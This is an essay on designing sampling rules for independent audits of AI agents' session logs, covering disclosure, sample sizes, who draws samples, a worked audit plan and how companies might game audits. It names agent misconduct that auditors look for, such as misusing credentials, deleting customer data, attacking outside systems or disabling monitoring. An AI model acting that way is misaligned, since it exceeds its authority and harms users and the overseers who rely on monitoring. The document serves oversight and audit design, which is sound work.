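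The scores are coarse, and they measure what a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. An evaluator who explained why nobody had reviewed the work could get full marks for that item. The newest report in the review is from February 2025, and disclosure has shown signs of improvement since then. For instance, METR's account of the Hugging Face investigation explains who selected each batch of transcripts and how.

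### Whether audits have to be comparable

Many auditors would say that no one has asked them to rank systems against each other. A hospital that wants to give an agent access to patient records needs an audit of that agent in that hospital, and it doesn't matter to the hospital how a bank's auditor drew a sample. Sekwenz and colleagues reject a single method for Digital Services Act audits on similar grounds.

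Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt much *red teaming* from their argument. In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, often to find what the paper calls an "existence proof", an example of a failure that nobody knew about.

Forcing every auditor to use the same items could make audits worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models that screen prompts for harmful content. The most accurate overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91 per cent of prompts from public test sets but only 34 per cent of 145 newly written ones. The researchers suspect that the model was overfitted to the public sets or had seen some of the prompts in training. A shared public test would have made this model easy to compare with its rivals and ranked it near the top.

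These are good arguments against a single method for all audits, but weaker ones against disclosing the method. To do any sound audit, an auditor must decide on the population, the unit, what counts as a deviation, how to select items and how large the sample should be. A reader needs the same information to judge whether two audits are comparable, and writing it down takes little work.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a test that would make some of these choices explicit. Somebody specifies an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. An assessor then runs a sampling test and issues a certificate that others can reproduce. Two certificates could each be sound for their own purpose, but they would mean the same thing only if the failure rate, the range of inputs and the permitted risk of error were the same for both.

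Six companies are due to hire external auditors under the White House accord, and journalists, customers and legislators will surely compare the results. Even a reader who cares about only one company will want to know whether it has improved since last year. Suppose its auditor reads 25 random sessions in the first year and finds no deviations, then reads 59 in the second and finds one. If the auditor allows no deviations in either year, the company passes and then fails, even though the upper limit on its deviation rate has fallen from 11.3 to 7.8 per cent.

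## What a common sampling rule could contain, and the objections to it

The company in that example seemed to get worse only because its auditor changed the sample size. A regulator could prevent such confusion with a fairly weak rule requiring auditors to publish how many sessions they read and how many deviations they found. Stronger rules could prevent more serious problems. The table lists the rules from weakest to strongest, and a regulator could add each rule to the ones above it.

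| Rule | What it would prevent | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the sample design | Readers taking a pass on 16 sessions for a pass on 3,000 | A sample too small for the claim |
| Write the plan before seeing the data | Changing the criteria or extending the sample after a bad result | A weak plan |
| Set minimum sizes | Samples too small for the claim | A large sample that the company picked |
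| Have the auditor or a neutral party draw the sample | The company choosing flattering transcripts | Careless reading |
| Have a public body inspect auditors' samples | Auditors ignoring their own plans | Records that the company has hidden from everyone |

### Disclosure and written plans

Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators complete an "audit card", a standard form covering who the auditors are, what they examined and how, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and any outside review. Evaluators would also state limitations, such as constraints on data sampling. The researchers leave finer details of method, which depend on the type of test, to other literature. A sampling rule would have to add those details: the population, the share of it missing from the sampling frame, the unit, the method of selection, and the number of items and deviations in each group.

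Governments have not settled on a form either. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government article, says evaluators should explain why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to, so that readers can judge whether the data suit the aim. The UK's AISI lists how flexible report templates should be among the questions government institutes have left open.

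The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published more detailed guidance, but mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a voluntary draft for developers, customers and third-party evaluators. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers statistical uncertainty and the number of trials per question, and encourages evaluators to consider reporting results for each question and releasing transcripts. The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat releasing transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating an agent's safety. When they checked transcripts of customer-service agents, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The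 final scores alone would not have revealed this.

A later NIST report comes closer to sampling theory because, according to ExecutiveGov, it separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. NIST used 22 language models and three benchmarks to test statistical models that estimate the broader accuracy. An auditor could use the same distinction to avoid presenting a score on 120 invented tests as the rate customers would experience.

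Platform auditors in the EU already have to describe the tests they designed before starting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, gives similar advice to third-party AI evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they run a test, and record every later change to the method. They should also compare automatic graders with human judgements on a representative sample. To judge whether a test has enough questions, they can use a power analysis, which calculates how likely the test is to detect a difference of a given size.

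This is sensible advice, but the network excludes tests of agents, attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out the interpretation of results. The question about the million sessions concerns an agent's propensity to overstep, so it falls outside the guidance on two counts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers yet another kind of test, which measures how much AI helps people carry out a task. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term for AI.)

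### Minimum sizes

Apart from the EU code's five samples, nobody seems to have proposed a minimum sample of an AI system's behaviour. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' management of AI. It has a compulsory annex on audit time and a clause on sampling when a company has several sites, but no clause heading mentions sampling a system's outputs.

NIST's other drafts also avoid fixed numbers. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a method for designing customised assessments instead of "one-size-fits-all tests". The outline for NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* puts specific methods only in an appendix because they are diverse and some are immature. In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), AI developers asked for a further appendix, on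 advanced general-purpose AI. A sampling rule would fit naturally there.

The minimum standards due in January under the White House accord probably won't contain a common sampling rule. Stan reports that each company has to set internal standards for its own technical safety controls, and no draft seems to be public yet. The standards could still give auditors specific requirements to test. If a company required staff to review every flagged session within a day, an auditor could sample flagged sessions and count the late reviews.

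Desai calls one commercial scheme promising. The AICPA and the certification provider AIUC now offer an examination of a company's controls together with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Desai mentions no minimum number of tests.

A regulator could link sample sizes to Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels by requiring more confidence at higher levels. The confidence levels and tolerable rates here are illustrative, and the sizes follow from the formula for samples with no deviations:

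| Level | Confidence | Tolerable rate 1% | Tolerable rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 90% | 230 | 2,302 |
| AAL-2 | 95% | 299 | 2,995 |
| AAL-3 | 99% | 459 | 4,603 |

Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-3 only doubles the sample size, so most of the extra assurance would have to come from better access and from proof that the logs are complete. The rule would also be better if it set the confidence level and the tolerable rate rather than the number of items. A flat minimum of 299 items is more than an auditor needs for a log of 400 sessions, and too few if the transcripts come from 30 templates.

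### Who draws the sample, and who checks the auditor

Platforms in the EU may not interfere with their auditors' choice of sample, and AI audits could adopt the same rule. But an auditor who wants to be hired again also has a reason to prefer a flattering sample, so it might be better for a neutral party to choose it. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that independent organisations run the tests AI companies cite when they release models, including tests that stay private. No single funder should be essential to such an organisation, and the companies should have no seats on its board.

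A public body can hold the sample, as NIST already does with the data for its performance tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency keeps this data hidden from developers. The programme, announced in July 2026, starts with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and doesn't test whether an agent exceeds its authority.

Brundage and colleagues, several of them at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to inspect auditors. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of audit quality. Inspectors could check a random sample quite easily by rerunning the draw from its recorded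 starting number and rereading some of the sessions that the auditor cleared.

### A one-page plan for the million sessions

The auditor first sorts deviations by severity into catastrophic, serious and minor. Catastrophic deviations include attacking an outside system or disabling the monitoring. Serious deviations are using credentials, or changing data, without a reason in the task. Opening an irrelevant file is minor. The class depends on what the agent did, not on the outcome, so deleting a customer's database is serious even if the customer had a backup.

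| Item | Plan | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All 1,000,000 sessions last quarter, including staff use and preview versions | Illustrative |
| Frame | The company's session index, matched against billing records; the conclusion covers only indexed sessions | None |
| Unit | One session, from the user's first message to the agent's last action | None |
| Groups | 400 sessions with administrator access, all read; 999,600 others, sampled | Illustrative |
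| Tolerable rates | Catastrophic acts: none anywhere. Serious deviations: none in the 400, 0.1% in the rest. All deviations together: 1% in the rest | Illustrative |
| Confidence | 95% | Convention |
| Sample | 3,400 random sessions. To pass: no serious deviations, and at most 24 deviations of any kind | Calculated from the rates and confidence |
| Extension | After exactly one serious deviation, 2,000 more random sessions, which must contain none. No other extension | Calculated |
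| Selection | The company seals the index and records; then both parties roll dice to start the random number generator. The company opens the sessions within two days | Illustrative |
| Grader checks | People read every sampled session, including 60 planted ones with known serious deviations. A second person rereads 300 cleared sessions | Illustrative |
| Missing records | A session that nobody can read counts as a serious deviation | None |
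| Targeted reading | 300 sessions flagged by the monitor, and a search of the whole log for catastrophic acts; reported separately | Illustrative |
| Expiry | The conclusion lapses when the company replaces the model or widens the agent's permissions | None |

The company seals the records by giving the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of them, which would no longer match if anyone changed a transcript after the draw.

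Suppose the readers miss nothing, and the agent commits serious deviations in 0.1 per cent of sessions. It has a 3.3 per cent chance of passing on the first 3,400 sessions and a further 1.5 per cent chance after the extension, so its total chance of passing is below 5 per cent. A much better agent, with a rate of 0.02 per cent, would still fail about 26 per cent of the time. Reading 7,752 sessions and allowing three serious deviations would reduce that to 7 per cent, but the auditor would have to read more than twice as much.

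The auditor plants the 60 sessions because readers miss some deviations. If the readers find no serious deviations in the 3,400 sessions, the upper limit on their rate is 0.088 per cent. The auditor divides this limit by the share of planted deviations that the readers caught, and the agent passes only if the result is below 0.1 per cent. If they caught 54 of the 60, the result is 0.098 per cent and the agent passes. After an extension, the limit is 0.099 per cent before this correction, so the agent passes only if the readers caught all 60. The correction is rough, because the planted deviations may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

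The rule on missing records is harsh, since two unreadable sessions in the sample are enough to fail the agent. But if a log has lost 0.2 per cent of its records, reading all the rest cannot show that fewer than 0.1 per cent of sessions contained a serious deviation.

The expiry rule matters because audits of a model's behaviour go out of date faster than other kinds of audit, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites an estimate that companies release major models about every 110 days, so a company may well have replaced its model by the time an auditor has finished with last quarter's log.

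### Box-ticking and gaming

Auditors can come to treat any minimum as all they need to do. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and EY's use of 25 items for YouTube is an example of a customary number persisting even when it doesn't match the auditor's own threshold. An auditor could read 3,400 sessions and report the result without asking whether the definition of a deviation made sense.

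Planted deviations would expose auditors who read carelessly, but only an expert can notice a bad definition. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process that still lets auditors choose their methods and adjust the scope when problems emerge. That freedom suits the targeted part of the plan, but an auditor who could change the random sample's size or criteria halfway through could no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

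Companies will also study the rule, but knowing that an auditor will draw 3,400 sessions doesn't help them much if the draw happens after the quarter has ended and the index is sealed. Their only safe strategy is to make the agent behave well in every session, which is the purpose of the audit. For new tests, the auditor can publish the method and keep the test items secret, as NIST does.

A company could game the definitions of the unit and the population more easily than the draw of the sample. It could split each 500-message session into ten sessions of 50 messages. If an agent overstepped once in every long session, the share of sessions in which it overstepped would then fall from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. The company could also move risky work to an internal tool outside the population. The auditor should therefore define the unit and the population, and keep the definitions the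 same from year to year.

### Acts that should never happen

For some acts, the only acceptable rate is zero, and no sample can establish that the rate is zero. Even if all 3,400 sampled sessions are clean, about 880 of the other sessions could contain an attack on an outside system. An auditor who wrote "no catastrophic acts found" next to a passing result could badly mislead readers.

Researchers at Princeton University recommend reporting worst cases and the spread of severity as well as averages. They argue that a system with rare but catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but harmlessly. A sampling rule could require a separate statement on catastrophic acts, covering what prevented them, how the auditor tested those barriers, what the searches could have missed, and how many sessions the sample leaves in doubt. A search for attacks over the network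 can skip sessions where the auditor has verified that the agent had no network access.

A related objection is that the 0.1 per cent rate for serious deviations could look like permission for 1,000 of them a quarter. A lower rate is possible but expensive, since at 0.01 per cent the auditor would need about 30,000 sessions with no serious deviations. The rate is a compromise between safety and cost, and a regulator should say so. The company should still investigate every serious deviation that anyone finds.

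### Privacy, cost and expert judgement

Customers may not want an outsider reading their sessions, and companies have secrets to protect. Random sampling is better for privacy than a full scan, which covers everyone, because the auditor opens only about one session in 300. The index can also be limited to a random identifier, a date and a group for each session.

Gomez and colleagues suggest ways to limit what internal auditors can see of the sessions themselves, including tiers of access, secure "clean rooms", and limits on time and volume. External auditors could work under similar limits. Brundage and colleagues would let part of the audit team read sensitive material on site, or use AI to summarise it. Summaries are a poor substitute for the sampled transcripts, because they could easily leave out the one action that made a session a deviation. If a contract rules out any access, the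 company should exclude those sessions from the population before the draw, and the auditor should report how many were excluded.

The plan takes about 370 hours of human reading at five minutes per session, excluding any extension and anything the search for catastrophic acts turns up. At an assumed $150 an hour, the reading would cost roughly $56,000, which fits easily within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic audit. If each session took 40 minutes, as some of UK AISI's long transcripts did, the reading would cost about $450,000. Only large auditors could do that much reading quickly, and small developers might not be able to pay for it.

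Having a small log also does little to reduce the sample a small developer needs. For a company with 10,000 sessions, an auditor would need about 2,590 clean ones, a quarter of the log, to show a rate below 0.1 per cent. A regulator could allow smaller companies a higher rate because fewer people are exposed. At 1 per cent, the auditor would need fewer than 300 sessions. But each customer would face a higher risk, so a higher allowed rate makes more sense for minor deviations than for serious ones.

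Desai wants requirements to match the risks, so that smaller firms can afford assessments. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. If such a fund also chose the auditors, it could give work to small audit firms and make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

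Finally, experts can find problems that a random draw would almost certainly miss. Someone who knows how agents misuse credentials may need only an afternoon to find a case that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. The plan therefore includes targeted reading, and one catastrophic act is enough to fail the agent, however the auditor found it. But in the Hugging Face investigation, random draws of messages showed how much OpenAI's targeted search had missed.

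If a targeted search finds a kind of deviation that the plan didn't define, the auditor should report it immediately. To say how common it is, the readers would have to reread the 3,400 sessions using the new definition, or the auditor could add the definition to the next quarter's plan.
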